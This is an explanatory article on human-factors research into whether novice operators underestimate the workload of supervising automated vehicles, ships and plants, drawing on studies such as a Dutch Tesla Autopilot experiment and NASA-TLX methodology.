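# Do inexperienced operators underestimate the mental effort of supervising automated systems?

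## What does supervising an automated system demand?

In supervisory control, a person monitors an automated system and directs it or takes over when necessary, instead of controlling it continuously. Pilots and chemical plant operators have worked this way for decades. Cars, ships, trains, drones and delivery robots now need similar supervision, and many of their supervisors sit in a control centre far from the machine. A remote operator is a person who monitors, assists or drives a vehicle, vessel or robot from another place.

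On the morning of 12 January 2026, an empty robotaxi operated by Waymo, Alphabet's self-driving company, stopped in Austin, Texas, for a school bus that was picking up children with its red lights flashing and its stop arms out. The car's software prompted a remote operator in Novi, Michigan, to say whether this was a school bus with active signals. The operator answered "No", and the car passed the bus while the arms were still out. Five other vehicles passed the same bus, and there was no crash. This account comes from *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary notice from the National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates transport accidents in the United States. The board has not yet determined the cause, so it is not yet known whether the operator had a poor image, hurried, or misread a clear one.

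To answer even a yes-or-no question about a bus, an operator has to open the camera views of an unfamiliar street, find the bus, make out its lights and arms, and reply quickly. Waymo says the average time between request and advice is a matter of seconds, according to Business Day's *Waymo defends use of remote assistance workers in US robotaxi operations* (2026).

### The claim in three parts

One claim about this work is that inexperienced operators underestimate the mental effort it takes, because the benefits they see in automation lead them to expect less of it. That sentence contains three statements:

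1. Less experienced operators underestimate the demand of supervising.
2. They underestimate it more than experienced operators do.
3. The benefits they see in automation cause the error.

Each can be true or false independently. Perhaps everyone underestimates the demand, regardless of experience. Or beginners may misjudge it more than veterans, but only because they have never experienced a failure, whatever they think of automation's benefits. A judgement can only be an underestimate relative to some criterion, such as performance on a second task or the person's own later rating.

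*Opportunities and Challenges of Operating Semi-Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) offers some support for the link between benefits and ease. Operators who had come to trust a consistent system, and who thought it safer, found the work easier and less demanding. Their attention sometimes drifted, but in other cases their trust helped them stay calm and manage a handover smoothly. The finding concerns how the work felt and does not establish that it was harder than it felt.

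### Demand, workload and effort

The everyday phrase "mental effort" blurs what a job requires with what a person puts into it. Task demand is what the task requires of anyone who does it to a given standard. Mental workload is the share of a person's limited mental resources that the task demand takes up. In *Human-Centered Design and Evaluation of a Workplace for the Remote Assistance* (2023), participants resolved routine problems for automated vehicles at a prototype workstation, and a second task made them slower. The paper attributes the slowdown to both tasks drawing on the same limited resources. On this account, accepting a request uses so few of those resources that a second task hardly interferes with it.

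Effort is the mental work an operator actually puts in, which can be less than the task demands. An operator who gives a demanding set of screens very little attention can truthfully report that the shift was easy, but that report understates what the task demanded.

German occupational science makes a similar distinction between stress and strain. In *Understanding teleoperation*, Nick, Damm and colleagues (2025) use "stress" for everything in the environment that affects a person psychologically, and "strain" for its immediate effect on that person. The same stress can produce different strain in two operators, or in one operator when rested and when tired. So a veteran who reports a lower workload than a beginner on an identical shift is not necessarily underestimating it. Experienced operators may already have mental models of the remote scene, as Nick and colleagues suggest, and so have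 less to keep in mind.

### Monitoring, assisting and driving

The demand also depends on the operator's role. *Remote Assistance or Remote Driving* (Hans and Walter, 2025) describes remote monitoring as watching the vehicle's behaviour and condition without being able to take over any of the driving. In remote assistance, the automation keeps driving, and a person gives it information or advice when it cannot handle a situation. In remote driving, the person steers, brakes and accelerates in real time.

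*Towards a Joint Understanding of Remote Operation for Vehicles* (Shi, Wolf and colleagues, 2026) starts from the definitions of remote assistance and remote driving in the standard of SAE International, an engineering body. It treats monitoring as a precondition of both rather than a separate form of remote operation, since nobody can sensibly advise or steer a vehicle without first observing and assessing its situation. The paper focuses on vehicles that normally drive themselves. In these vehicles, the automation requests remote driving, a person drives for a limited time or stretch of road, and the automation then continues the trip.

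Companies use these forms differently. Waymo has about 70 assistance agents on duty at any time. It told a US senator that they "are not passively monitoring" its cars and that the car's software contacts them. Tesla's remote operators may drive a car at up to 10 miles per hour, according to the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey's *Remote Back Seat Operators*, which collected answers from seven companies. *Control Center Framework for Teleoperation Support of Automated Vehicles on Public Roads* (2025) lists communication, emergency handling and fleet management as control centre duties in addition to driving-related tasks.

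### The task, step by step

The early steps of supervision are easiest to see in long hours of monitoring. *Review of Explainable Decision Support and Adaptive Human-Machine Interfaces for Automation Transparency* (2025) describes a proposal for one operator to supervise up to six automated ships in quiet open sea, spending about ten minutes of every hour on each. The review doubts that current displays properly support monitoring even one ship. Six ships would fill the hour, and while the operator inspects one, the other five go unwatched. The operator therefore has to sample, deciding where to look and when. An operator ashore also lacks the cues that would direct attention on board, such as a change in the ship's motion or a movement at the edge of vision.

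To interpret a reading on a display, the operator must compare it with the value expected at that moment, and must keep that expectation up to date. The operator must then tell real changes from noise, using limited sensors and a delayed link. A strict threshold for detecting a deviation leads the operator to miss faults, while a loose one leads to chasing false alarms. A control system can make detection harder by correcting for a growing fault, so that the trend shows only once the system can no longer control it.

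Once operators detect a problem, they must diagnose it. The problem may be obvious, or it may be an edge case, a situation outside what the software learned to recognise. Mutzenich, Durant and colleagues (2021), in *Updating our understanding of situation awareness in relation to remote operators*, give the example of a trailer shaped like a giant dog, which software may classify as an animal moving at motorway speed. A human driver would recognise the trailer at once, if the picture is good enough. The operator must then decide whether to act, wait or call someone else, and may have little time to do so in traffic.

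Intervening can mean confirming a suggestion, drawing a path or driving the vehicle remotely. The companies that gave figures to Markey's office reported average one-way delays from 100 to at least 300 milliseconds. The office cites research suggesting that a 300-millisecond delay can make remote driving dangerous, and knows of no established limit for remote assistance. Finally, before handing back control, the operator must judge that the difficulty is over and that the automation can handle what comes next. The next call may involve a different vehicle, street and problem.

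All of these steps depend on situation awareness, which means knowing what is happening, what it means and what is likely to happen next. Someone who monitors the system can build this knowledge before anything goes wrong. An assistant whom the software calls has a shorter job, but not necessarily an easier one, because they skip sampling and detection and have to start diagnosing with no knowledge of the scene.

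### Bainbridge's ironies

Bainbridge (1983), in *Ironies of Automation*, made the classic argument that automation can leave people with a harder job. She wrote mainly about process plants, with some examples from flight decks. She argued that designers automate whatever they can and leave the operator with an arbitrary collection of tasks they could not think how to automate. The operator must also check that the automation works and take over if it does not.

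Taking over manual control from an automated system requires practised skill. An experienced plant operator moves a process to a new level smoothly and with few actions, while a beginner makes it swing back and forth around the target. But physical skill fades without use, so an expert who has spent years monitoring may now control the process like a beginner. Knowledge of the process fades too, because people easily recall only what they use often. Operators also tend to have to take over when something is already wrong, which is when they need more skill and a lighter workload than average.

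The operator also needs an up-to-date picture of the process. Bainbridge noted that manual operators might come into the control room 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for what the plant was doing. An operator who suddenly takes over from automation has not had this preparation, and must either act on minimal information or wait until they have had time to check and think.

Bainbridge argued that monitoring an automated system is harder than it looks. Vigilance studies going back to 1950 had found that even highly motivated people cannot keep effective visual attention on a source where very little happens for more than about half an hour. Alarms can replace this watching, but then somebody has to notice when the alarms fail. Operators are also expected to check a system that was installed because it does the job better than they do. Bainbridge thought the job was "very boring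 but very responsible" for an operator without the skill to take over. She knew of one plant where managers had to be present during the night shift, or the operators would switch the process to manual.

She concluded that, counterintuitively, the most successful automated systems, which rarely need a person, may need the greatest investment in training. She also reported a concern that the automated plants of her day relied on the skills of former manual operators, which later generations could not be expected to have.

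Bainbridge's conclusions may apply only partly to remote operators. She based much of her paper on reasoning from a small number of studies, and Nick and colleagues warn that findings from traditional control rooms do not transfer directly to remote work, where requests arrive one after another from changing places. Bainbridge also acknowledged that frequent alarms give operators plenty of practice, so a remote assistant who answers questions all day may avoid much of the skill loss she described, at least for common kinds of question. Outsiders cannot check this, since all seven companies refused to tell Markey's office how often their remote operators step in. For humans in the driver's seat, failures can be rare. Mutzenich and colleagues report that Waymo's test cars in California drove 1.45 million miles in 2019 and handed over to a trained human 110 times, or about once every 13,000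 miles. That count excludes requests for advice.

### What makes remote work demanding

Bainbridge explains why the remaining work is hard in general. Nick and colleagues built a framework to explain why one call is harder than another, based on the properties of the situation itself. The four that matter most here are how predictable the handover is, how long the operator has to decide, how many vehicles or robots need watching, and how good the operator's view is. They work through these properties in invented scenarios.

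A driverless freight train detects that the track is not set for its planned route. The operator gets an alert, checks the switch through fixed cameras and moves it remotely. The cause is clear, the handover is predictable, and there are no passengers or other traffic to think about.

An automated shuttle bus gives the operator much more to do. The bus may stop at a city junction with blocked sightlines and ambiguous markings because its software can't interpret the scene reliably, even though nothing has broken. Control passes at once to the operator, who has to identify the problem from the onboard cameras and then drive through mixed traffic, perhaps in rain or darkness, while the passengers wait for an explanation.

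In the last scenario, a hospital robot reports an obstacle in a corridor, and the operator plans a new route. The operator doesn't have to respond within seconds, but is still responsible for the rest of the fleet, and attending to one robot leaves less attention for the others.

Nick and colleagues expect the shuttle to put a high load on working memory, because its surroundings change quickly and the operator must keep revising their mental picture of them. The hospital fleet is taxing because the operator must maintain several such pictures at once. The framework is based on existing theory and discussion among experts, and its developers say they have not yet validated it empirically. It also doesn't weight the properties, so it cannot show whether six quiet ships demand more than one shuttle in trouble. It does suggest what a newcomer might misjudge. Newcomers can count the vehicles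 on the screens, but how suddenly a call can come, or how little a wet camera shows at night, is easier to appreciate after working some shifts.

### Three kinds of experience

What would such a newcomer be lacking? "Inexperienced" can mean several things, and people often have one kind of experience without the others.

Task experience is practice in doing the work by hand. For *How should drivers' use of Automated Lane Keeping Systems (ALKS) be assessed?*, Bazilinskyy, Heikoop and colleagues studied eight professional driving assessors with more of this experience than most drivers, each of whom drove over 20,000 kilometres a year. The assessors thought aloud while supervising a car in real traffic jams. It was a "Wizard-of-Oz" vehicle, in which a person secretly plays the part of the automation. Driving by hand had given the assessors no practice in watching a car drive itself.

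Automation experience is practice in using the automated system. For example, a nurse who has sent blood samples by hospital robot every day for years would have automation experience. She knows how the robots behave at lifts and doors and which corridor gives them trouble, though she has never steered one around an obstacle or been responsible for the fleet.

Supervision experience is practice in monitoring a system and intervening, including during failures. Bainbridge's later generation of plant operators would have supervision experience but no task experience, after years of watching displays and answering alarms at a plant they had never run by hand. If such an operator moved to a plant with an unfamiliar control system, they would also lack automation experience, but they would keep the habits of checking and stepping in.

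An expert ship's navigator starting work in a shore control centre is therefore still a beginner at supervising. She may accurately judge how hard it is to bring a ship through a narrow channel but have no idea how much mental effort it takes to supervise six ships for an uneventful hour. So comparing "experienced" with "inexperienced" people can test the claim only for the kind of experience in which the two groups differ.

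## How can one tell that an operator has underestimated the demand?

Suppose a trainee in a shore control centre watches six automated ships for an hour and then rates the workload at 30 out of 100. That rating alone cannot show whether she has underestimated the demand, because there is no objective standard, or "actual" workload, to check it against. Hart and Staveland acknowledged this in *Development of NASA-TLX (Task Load Index)*, which introduced a workload questionnaire now used across many industries. Workload has no physical unit and no clear zero or upper limit.

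Yeh and Wickens (1984), in *The Dissociation of Subjective Measures of Mental Workload and Performance*, cite an earlier view that an operator who feels loaded is loaded. On that view, people cannot be wrong about their own workload, just as they cannot be wrong about being in pain. They can still misjudge related things, such as their spare capacity or how hard tomorrow's shift will be. Researchers need a criterion to identify underestimation, and they have four main comparisons to choose from.

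### Four comparisons

The most direct test compares an operator's rating of their mental effort with the load measured during the same stretch of work. An operator who reports an easier drive with the automation on, but responds more slowly to a second task, may have underestimated the mental effort. *Automated driving reduces perceived workload, but monitoring causes higher cognitive load than manual driving* (Stapel, Mullakkal-Babu and Happee, 2019) makes this comparison for drivers in a Tesla on Dutch motorways. The two measures are hard to compare because ratings are in points, while measured load is in units such as milliseconds or heartbeats.

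Comparing a person's forecast with their later rating avoids this difficulty, because both use the same scale. If a trainee predicts a rating of 30 before her first shift and gives 55 after it, she has underestimated the work by 25 points relative to her later rating. This comparison suits the part of the claim about what people expect from automation. However, her standard may have changed by the time she gives the later rating. Hart and Staveland thought that people rate a task by comparing it with similar tasks they remember, and a week of shifts gives the trainee new tasks to compare. The shift must also resemble the one she imagined. If she forecast a calm hour and an engine failed, she may have misjudged how eventful the shift would be rather than how hard such work is.

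Confidence can also be measured in the same unit as performance. An operator who expects to notice nine faults out of ten and notices six is overconfident. Researchers have asked robot supervisors for confidence ratings. But confidence is a judgement of one's own ability, so an overconfident operator may still know that the task is very demanding. The review *Mental workload and driving* (Paxion, Galy and Berthelon, 2014) reports that novice drivers tend to overrate their abilities and underrate their risk of an accident.

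People can also judge their performance fairly well while giving workload ratings that are unrelated to it. *What do subjective workload scales really measure?* (Matthews, De Winter and Hancock, 2019) reports results for 342 people who spent 12 minutes watching for rare signals. Those who performed worse tended to rate their performance lower (a correlation of 0.42), but overall workload ratings were almost uncorrelated with performance (0.01). The 0.42 correlation does not show that people were well calibrated, since everyone could overrate their performance by the same amount without weakening it.

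Comparing novices' ratings of mental effort with experts' cannot by itself show that novices underestimate the demand, because the same work can take more effort from a novice. Paxion and colleagues explain, for example, that experienced drivers do much of the driving automatically. Suppose supervising takes up 70% of a novice's mental resources and 50% of an expert's. If both rate it at 50, the novice has underestimated it by 20 points. If the novice rates it at 70 and the expert at 50, the novice appears to exaggerate, but both ratings are correct. An expert may even give the higher rating because she does more of the job, such as checking displays that the novice ignores.

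### How the NASA-TLX works

Most of the ratings in this field come from the NASA Task Load Index, or NASA-TLX, which has six scales:

- **Mental demand:** how much thinking and perceiving the task required.
- **Physical demand:** how much physical activity it required.
- **Temporal demand:** how much pressure the person felt from the pace.
- **Performance:** how successful and satisfied the person was.
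- **Effort:** how hard the person had to work, mentally and physically, to perform at that level.
- **Frustration:** how insecure, discouraged, irritated, stressed or annoyed the person felt.

Each scale is a line with 20 equal intervals, and researchers convert the response to a score from 0 to 100. Higher scores mean more load, so the performance scale runs from success to failure. Matthews and colleagues note that some people may therefore misread it.

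In the full version, which NASA describes in its manual, the person also sees all 15 possible pairs of scales and picks the one in each pair that contributed more to the workload. A scale's weight is the number of times the person picks it, from 0 to 5. The researcher multiplies each rating by its scale's weight, adds the results and divides by 15. The raw version skips the weights and averages the six ratings.

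The raw and weighted versions can give quite different scores. An operator might rate mental demand at 70, physical demand at 10, temporal demand at 40, performance at 30, effort at 60 and frustration at 30. Her raw score is 40. If her weights, in the same order, are 5, 0, 3, 2, 4 and 1, her weighted score is about 53. The low physical demand of desk work pulls down the raw score, even though the job is mostly mental.

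Researchers often skip the weighting. *Investigating the Task Load* (2025) mentions the time it takes and evidence that weighted and raw scores correlate highly in some cases. Hart (2006), in *NASA-Task Load Index (NASA-TLX); 20 Years Later*, found 29 studies that compared the weighted and raw versions. The raw version was more sensitive in some, less sensitive in others and equally sensitive in the rest.

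The ratings are reasonably stable. When Hart and Staveland's participants rated the same tasks again four weeks later, the new ratings correlated at 0.83 with the first set. But ratings given on a computer averaged 7 points higher than ratings on paper, so the medium alone may explain a difference of that size between two studies. Hart adds that a very different task just beforehand can shift a rating, and that people adjust how much of the scale they use to fit the tasks in the experiment. A supervisor rating a whole shift must also reduce its quiet and frantic periods to a single number from memory, in which, according to Matthews and colleagues, the busiest moments can count for too much.

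### The detection-response task

The detection-response task measures mental load without relying on drivers' own ratings. Stapel and colleagues played drivers a one-second tone every three to five seconds and strapped a button to each driver's right index finger. They told drivers to press the button as soon as they heard the tone but to keep their attention on the road. Responding to the tone takes attention that the main task also needs, so slower responses and missed tones indicate less spare capacity.

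Stapel and colleagues cite benchmarks from the international standard for the task. Ordinary driving slows responses by about 52 milliseconds compared with not driving. Repeating each number from a spoken list while driving slows them by another 99 milliseconds. Repeating the number before the latest one, which requires the driver to hold a number in memory, slows them by 232 milliseconds compared with ordinary driving.

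The task itself adds some load. Drivers rated mental demand at 32% without the tones and 37% with them. Other activity can also mask the effect of interest. Drivers in the same study responded 240 milliseconds more slowly while they were talking. Matthews and colleagues also point out that researchers cannot fully control how people divide their attention, so one driver may put the tone first and another the road. They add that the hand movements of steering through bends might delay the button press, regardless of the driver's mental load.

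A slow response can also come from too little load, because bored or drowsy people respond slowly. Researchers can check for this by asking drivers how sleepy they feel and measuring whether their responses slow during the drive. They can also compare quiet roads with busy ones. If automation slows responses more in heavy traffic, drowsiness is an unlikely cause.

### Brain and heart signals

Researchers can record bodily signals continuously without giving the operator an extra task. Electroencephalography, or EEG, picks up the brain's electrical activity through electrodes on the scalp, and researchers measure its strength, or power, in different frequency bands. *EEG Based Workload and Stress Assessment During Remote Ship Operations* (2022) reports nine experiments with shore control centre operators. Power in the two fastest bands, beta and gamma, was highly correlated with the operators'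 ratings of workload and stress.

That agreement does not hold everywhere. Matthews and colleagues describe four simulation studies of work such as running a nuclear plant or operating unmanned vehicles. Making the task harder raised people's ratings every time, but bodily signals responded differently from one setting to another. Beta power, for example, sometimes rose with demand and sometimes fell. A researcher therefore cannot use a relationship found with ships to detect misjudgement among drone operators.

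Near-infrared measurement tracks the flow of oxygenated blood to active parts of the brain by shining light through the scalp. In *Assessment of the mental workload of trainee pilots of remotely operated aircraft* (Tang, Si and colleagues, 2022), 41 trainees flew a simulated remote aircraft by joystick once a day for five days. On the first day, the trainees' peak in oxygenated blood on the left side of the brain lasted 284 seconds on average, compared with 183 seconds for experienced pilots. By the fifth day, the trainees' average had fallen to 170 seconds.

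This suggests that the task demanded more mental effort from the trainees at first, but the evidence is weak. Their whole session also shortened, from 464 to 289 seconds, which may partly explain the shorter peak. And they were flying by hand rather than supervising an automated system.

Heart rate tends to rise with mental effort, while the variation between beats tends to fall. But the heart mainly serves the body's other needs, and it also responds to movement, breathing, speech and emotion. In the study by Stapel and colleagues, changes in grip on the wheel disturbed the finger sensor. Their heart data showed no difference between quiet and busy motorways, although the ratings and response times did. People also differ in their resting heart rate and in which bodily signals respond to demand, so researchers do better to measure each person's change from rest than to compare raw values.

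### Why ratings and performance can diverge

Matthews and colleagues report a study in which workload ratings and the signals from five bodily sensors were largely independent of one another. They doubt that better instruments would make these measures agree closely, and suggest that "workload" may cover several different things. If so, a low rating beside a high measured load does not necessarily mean that the operator has underestimated the demand.

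In *Dissociation of performance and subjective measures of workload*, Wickens and Yeh (1988) proposed a theory of when workload ratings and performance diverge. In a dissociation, people perform better on the version of a task that they rate as harder. According to the theory, this happens because the two measures depend on different things. Perceived workload increases with the total mental resources a person invests and with the demands on working memory, which holds the information a person is currently using. Performance also depends on how efficiently people use those resources and on whether two tasks compete for the same ones.

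The theory identifies three situations in which the measures diverge:

- **People try harder.** They perform better and also report more workload.
- **They must coordinate several tasks or displays.** This burdens working memory, so ratings rise more than performance suffers.
- **Two tasks compete for the same resources.** Performance drops, but ratings mainly follow the total investment and hardly register the competition.

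In earlier work that Yeh and Wickens describe, participants used a joystick to track a target on a screen. They performed two easy tasks at once better than one hard task, but found the two together harder. An aid that showed where the cursor was heading improved their tracking, but they rated the work as harder than their performance would suggest because they had two things to watch. They had no false belief about the task in either case.

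Yeh and Wickens then ran three experiments that combined tracking with a memory task. The results supported most of the theory, but ratings depended as much on making responses as on perceiving and thinking. Yeh and Wickens had expected perceiving and thinking to matter more.

That exception matters for automated driving, which removes most of the steering and adds monitoring. If ratings depend heavily on making responses, drivers could rate their workload lower because they steer less. Monitoring could also take attention away from the tone and slow their responses to it. Ratings would then fall while the measured load rose, even if drivers had judged the total work correctly. This is an inference from the laboratory tasks, none of which involved supervising automation.

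### An invented example

In a hypothetical experiment, novices and experienced users of a driving system each drive by hand and then with the automation on.

| Group | Change in response time with automation | Change in workload rating |
|---|---|---|
| Novices | 50 ms slower | none |
| Experienced users | 50 ms slower | 15 points lower |

The measured load rises equally in both groups. Novices' ratings of the load do not rise, and experienced users' ratings fall, so the gap between measured and rated load is larger in the experienced group. This seems to contradict the claim that inexperienced operators underestimate the demand more.

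But this still compares two different scales, and there is no way to convert milliseconds into questionnaire points. If 50 milliseconds corresponds to two points, which is less than half of one interval on the questionnaire, the novices' flat ratings are about right. If it corresponds to 20 points, the novices have missed a large increase.

Response times and ratings have different units, so researchers sometimes divide each change by the standard deviation for that measure, which describes how much people differ. If the standard deviation is 100 milliseconds for response times and 20 points for ratings, the novices' gap is 0.5 standard deviations. The experienced users' gap is 1.25, the sum of a 0.5 slowdown and a 0.75 fall in ratings. If the experienced users' ratings had varied more, with a standard deviation of 30 points, their gap would be only 1.0 with the same averages. This method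 measures the size of each change relative to the differences between people, and it doesn't measure how far anyone's judgement is from the truth.

The 15-point fall might not reflect a change in mental demand. The raw NASA-TLX score would fall that much if physical demand dropped by 30 points and temporal demand, effort and frustration by 20 each, while mental demand and performance stayed the same. Experienced users could then be accurately reporting that the drive is more comfortable but just as mentally demanding. Novices might feel the same physical relief, but the unfamiliar system might frustrate them so much that their overall score doesn't fall.

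The experienced users' ratings fell by 15 points more than the other group's, although both groups' responses slowed equally. The example therefore shows only that something affected the experienced users' ratings but not their response times. It could be misjudgement, comfort or general satisfaction with the car.

### Telling misjudgement from dissociation

Analysing the mental demand scale separately would remove some of the ambiguity. *Dissociations among measures of mental workload* describes an experiment in which people received feedback on how far they were from a goal. The further away they seemed to be, the higher they rated their workload, but the other measures did not show the same pattern. Ratings on the scales about the task matched the performance results, while ratings on the scales about the person changed with the feedback. The specific dissociations predicted did not appear,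 but the results are a reason not to rely on the total score.

A reference task, which Hart and Staveland recommend for making ratings more comparable, could also help with the problem of units. Researchers could have people drive by hand while repeating numbers, and adjust the number task's difficulty until their responses slowed as much as they do with automation. They could then ask whether this or supervising the automation was more mentally demanding. If experienced users chose driving with the number task and novices judged the two equally demanding, the difference would be harder to attribute to the rating scales. The result would not be conclusive, because repeating numbers and watching traffic use partly different mental resources.

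A better test would compare people's expected response times with their actual ones, using the same unit for both. Before the drive, researchers could ask people whether they will respond to the tone faster or slower with the automation on, and by how much. Someone who expects to be faster but is slower was wrong about their spare capacity, and a difference between scales can't explain the error. Researchers could ask again after the drive to find out whether people noticed the change in their response times.

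Researchers can also look at what operators do. Matthews and colleagues suggest that a workload measure can be useful if it predicts important outcomes, even if nobody knows exactly what it measures. Stapel and colleagues recommend measuring how well people monitor, as well as their spare capacity. If the operators with the widest gap between their workload ratings and their measured load also take on more side tasks and miss more failures, the gap is a useful warning sign, whether it comes from misjudgement or from the scales. If they monitor as well as everyone else, a low rating may only mean that they find the work comfortable.

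## Do drivers underestimate the effort of watching automation?

In a typical laboratory vigilance task, a person watches a monotonous display and responds to an occasional signal. In *Vigilance Requires Hard Mental Work and Is Stressful*, Warm, Parasuraman and Matthews (2008) reviewed different types of vigilance task, workload ratings, brain measurements and studies of stress, and concluded that such tasks are mentally demanding and stressful. They rejected the traditional view that the tasks take little mental effort and that people get worse at them over time because too little stimulation lowers their arousal.

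Psychologists still disagree about why performance declines on vigilance tasks. The review *Mapping between cognitive theories and psycho-physiological models of attention system performance* divides the theories into two groups. Underload theories hold that the task is so dull that attention drifts, while overload theories hold that it drains a limited supply of mental resources. Another review, *Understanding vigilance and its decrement*, reports support for overload theories, because performance declines more when the task is more demanding. If boredom were the whole explanation, a more demanding task should hold attention better. Early underload theories also couldn't explain why people consistently find vigilance tasks effortful, tiring and stressful, although later versions based on mind wandering explain this better.

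These findings support only part of the claim that inexperienced operators underestimate the effort of supervising automation. People who have just finished a vigilance task report that it was hard, so they do notice the effort. Those who misjudge it are more likely to be observers or people who have not yet done the task, such as newcomers before a first shift.

Supervisors can also stop watching the automation closely, which laboratory participants mostly cannot do. *Autopilot, Mind Wandering, and the Out of the Loop Performance Problem* (Gouraud, Delorme and Berberian, 2017) describes a simulator study in which pilots flew the approach to an airport. The pilots' minds wandered more at higher levels of automation when they had no interaction with the system. A pilot who reports an easy flight may have stopped watching, so a fair test of whether people underestimate the effort needs participants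 who keep watching.

### An experiment on Dutch motorways

Stapel and colleagues ran such a test in March 2017. Sixteen people drove a Tesla Model S over about 150 kilometres of Dutch motorway, partly by hand and partly with Autopilot. Autopilot steers and adjusts the speed, but the driver must watch the road, keep their hands on the wheel and step in when necessary. The researchers repeatedly told the drivers to stay attentive, and a safety instructor sat next to them.

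Eight of the drivers were Tesla owners from a Dutch and Belgian internet forum. Seven used Autopilot daily, and the eighth had covered 10,000 kilometres with it. The other eight drivers had never used driving automation, and the researchers excluded anyone who used adaptive cruise control, which matches a car's speed to the traffic ahead. On average, drivers in both groups were in their early forties and had held a licence for just over 20 years. The groups therefore had similar task experience, at least in years, but very different automation experience.

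Each person drove on a busy road and a quiet one, both by hand and with automation. The busy road was the eastern part of Amsterdam's ring motorway, where traffic constantly joins and leaves. The quiet one was a straight two-lane stretch between Almere and Lelystad, where drivers usually ended up behind a lorry at about 85 kilometres per hour. Each of the four drives included five minutes without the detection-response task and five minutes with it. Afterwards, the drivers filled in the raw NASA-TLX. Averages for each group were as follows:

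| Group and road | Response time by hand | Response time with automation | Workload rating by hand | Workload rating with automation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Owners, busy road | 491 ms | 548 ms | 48.3 | 24.3 |
| Owners, quiet road | 386 ms | 379 ms | 32.0 | 10.2 |
| Newcomers, busy road | 460 ms | 532 ms | 42.6 | 42.9 |
| Newcomers, quiet road | 420 ms | 451 ms | 29.6 | 24.7 |

Newcomers rated automated driving about as demanding as driving by hand. Averaged over the two roads, their ratings were 2 points lower with automation, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Owners rated automated driving 23 points lower than driving by hand.

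Response times did not match the ratings. Averaged over both groups and both roads, drivers took 38 milliseconds longer to respond with automation than without it. The slowdown was 64 milliseconds on the busy road, slightly more than ordinary driving adds to response time, but only 13 milliseconds on the quiet road. The difference between the roads was not quite statistically significant (p = 0.065).

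Drivers did not reliably miss more tones with automation. But they missed only about 2% to 4% of the tones, and with 72 tones per drive, a single miss changes the rate by 1.4 percentage points. The measure was probably too coarse to detect a small effect.

Boredom probably does not explain the slower responses. Drivers reported being no sleepier with automation, and their responses did not slow over time. Automation also slowed their responses more in heavy traffic.

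Stapel and colleagues found a similar pattern on the mental demand scale by itself, meaning the owners also reported that automated driving took less thought. Physical comfort alone therefore cannot explain their low ratings.

### Who misjudged the load more?

Stapel and colleagues concluded that drivers underestimate the load of attentive monitoring. The clearest evidence comes from the owners on the busy road, who responded 57 milliseconds more slowly with automation but rated the drive 24 points easier. The two measures moved in opposite directions, so the result does not depend on how many milliseconds correspond to a point on the questionnaire. But the owners could have rated the drive easier because they were steering less, which would be a dissociation of the kind Wickens and Yeh described.

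It is harder to tell whether the newcomers underestimated the load. On the busy road, their responses slowed by 72 milliseconds but their ratings stayed the same, so the answer depends on how much their ratings should have risen.

The effect of traffic gives a rough estimate of how much ratings should rise when responses slow. Averaged over all drivers, the busy road slowed responses by 99 milliseconds and raised ratings by about 15 points. If automation affected the two measures in the same proportion, the newcomers' average slowdown of about 52 milliseconds should have raised their ratings by 8 points. Their ratings instead fell by 2 points, about 10 below the estimate. The owners' average slowdown of 25 milliseconds should have raised their ratings by about 4 points, but their ratings fell by 23, about 27 below the estimate.

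This calculation is only illustrative, because automation may not affect ratings and response times in the same proportion as traffic does. Still, the comparison goes against the claim that less experienced people underestimate the effort more. Both groups may have underestimated it, but the people who used the automation every day appear to have underestimated it more.

Automation lowered the owners' ratings significantly more than the newcomers' (p = 0.03). On average, it slowed the newcomers' responses about twice as much as the owners', but with so few drivers that difference could be chance (p = 0.28). The experiment therefore suggests that experience reduces how much load people report, but does not establish that it reduces the measured load of monitoring.

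### How far to trust the comparison

The samples were tiny. Missing data left response times for only six owners and ratings for only seven. On the busy road with automation, the standard deviation of the owners' response times was 212 milliseconds, nearly four times the average slowdown. Comparing each driver with and without automation is more reliable, because a driver who is generally slow will be slow in both conditions. Stapel and colleagues report that these within-person effects were very consistent among participants.

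One of the eight "owners" was the study's safety instructor. He had watched eight other people do the experiment before taking part, and may have guessed what it was meant to show. Two owners drove in heavy rain, and two did not follow all the instructions on the quiet road. One of those two left adaptive cruise control on for half of the drive that was supposed to be manual.

The owners had also chosen to buy the car and join a forum about it, and people who find Autopilot exhausting are presumably less likely to do either. Stapel and colleagues suggest that owners' workload ratings may have reflected their general satisfaction with the car. If so, a less enthusiastic sample might rate the workload higher. Members of this forum also actively discussed what the system could and couldn't do, so they may have been better informed than typical owners, who might misjudge the work even more.

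The owners also differed from the newcomers in ways unrelated to automation. They had driven more in the past year, an average of 26,500 kilometres compared with 15,000, and they were driving a familiar make of car. They also rated driving by hand on the busy road as slightly harder than the newcomers did, at 48 points compared with 43. Perhaps people who are used to automation come to see ordinary driving as a chore. That would account for only about 6 points of the 24-point fall in their ratings on that road.

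Stapel and colleagues propose that future studies assign experienced users to different makes of car or group people by their attitude to automation. A more direct solution would be to give automation to people who had not chosen it and test them before and after they got used to it. Researchers at the University of Utah later did something close to this.

### Other studies of newcomers and experienced users

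Stapel and colleagues compared their results with several earlier road studies. The most similar is by Solís-Marcos, Ahlström and Kircher (2018), who tested newcomers and owners in a Volvo S90 with a system that steers and controls speed. The owners had used the system for four and a half months on average. All the drivers also performed a visual task inside the car.

With the automation on, the drivers looked at this task for longer but got more of their answers wrong. They rated their mental effort lower with automation (67%) than without it (79%), although their performance suggested that they had no more capacity to spare than when driving without it. The Dutch experiment showed the same pattern. However, 67% is still a fairly high rating, and the visual task itself probably accounts for much of that effort.

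Owners in the Volvo study looked at the road for less time per glance than newcomers did. They also looked at the other task for longer at a time, especially with automation, while newcomers did not change the length of their glances. But owners performed the task no better. They may have thought they had more attention to spare than they did, but we cannot tell from the glances alone.

Naujoks, Purucker and Neukum (2016) tested drivers in congested traffic in a Mercedes with adaptive cruise control and steering assistance. Drivers who had used adaptive cruise control before did more secondary tasks with automation than without, particularly at low speeds, but newcomers did not. Stapel and colleagues interpret this as a sign that experience can free up mental resources in traffic moving at less than 60 kilometres per hour. If so, an experienced driver who reports less workload in a traffic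 jam may be right rather than underestimating the effort. However, the experienced drivers may instead have done more secondary tasks because they paid less attention to the road. Distinguishing between these explanations would require a measure of how well they were monitoring.

The other studies show how widely newcomers' ratings can vary. Banks and Stanton (2016) had people with no previous training drive a prototype. The drivers rated their workload at 42% with automation and 27% by hand. But the automation had problems, and the drivers also had to perform three lateral manoeuvres and answer an interviewer's questions. These newcomers noticed that automation had made their drive harder.

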